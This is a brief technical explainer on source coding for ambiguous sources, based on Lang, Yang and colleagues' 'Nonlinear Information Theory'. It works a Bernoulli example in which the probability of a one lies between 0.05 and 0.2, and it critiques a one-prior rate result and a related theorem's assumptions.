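Claude Shannon's source coding theorem shows that the shortest code for long messages needs about Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x)) bits per symbol when successive symbols are independent and symbol x has probability p(x). This quantity is called entropy. In *Nonlinear Information Theory*, Lang, Yang and colleagues (2026) replace this entropy with the highest entropy over a set of distributions. They prove versions of Shannon's theorems for compressing messages, sending them through a noisy channel, and compressing them with some errors allowed.

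For example, suppose each symbol is 1 with a probability between 0.05 and 0.2, and 0 otherwise. The highest entropy is 0.72 bits per symbol, and a code that uses slightly more bits per symbol than this can make the probability of an error small under every prior. By the law of large numbers, a long message of n symbols will almost certainly contain at most slightly more than 20 percent ones, and there are about 2^(0.72n) such messages. Consistency over time does not matter, because the sender chooses the code once.

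Lang and colleagues also study codes that need to work under only one of the priors. Their formula gives a rate of 0.19 bits in this example, which can't be right, because even the most predictable source in the set has an entropy of 0.29 bits. The theorem in *Revisiting Shannon's Source Coding Theorem* avoids the contradiction by also assuming that each message's highest probability under any of the priors, summed over all messages of length n, is at most some fixed number for every n. With independent symbols, this sum is 1.15ⁿ in the example. It stays bounded only if the distribution of each symbol is known, so the theorem as stated there does not apply to ambiguous sources.
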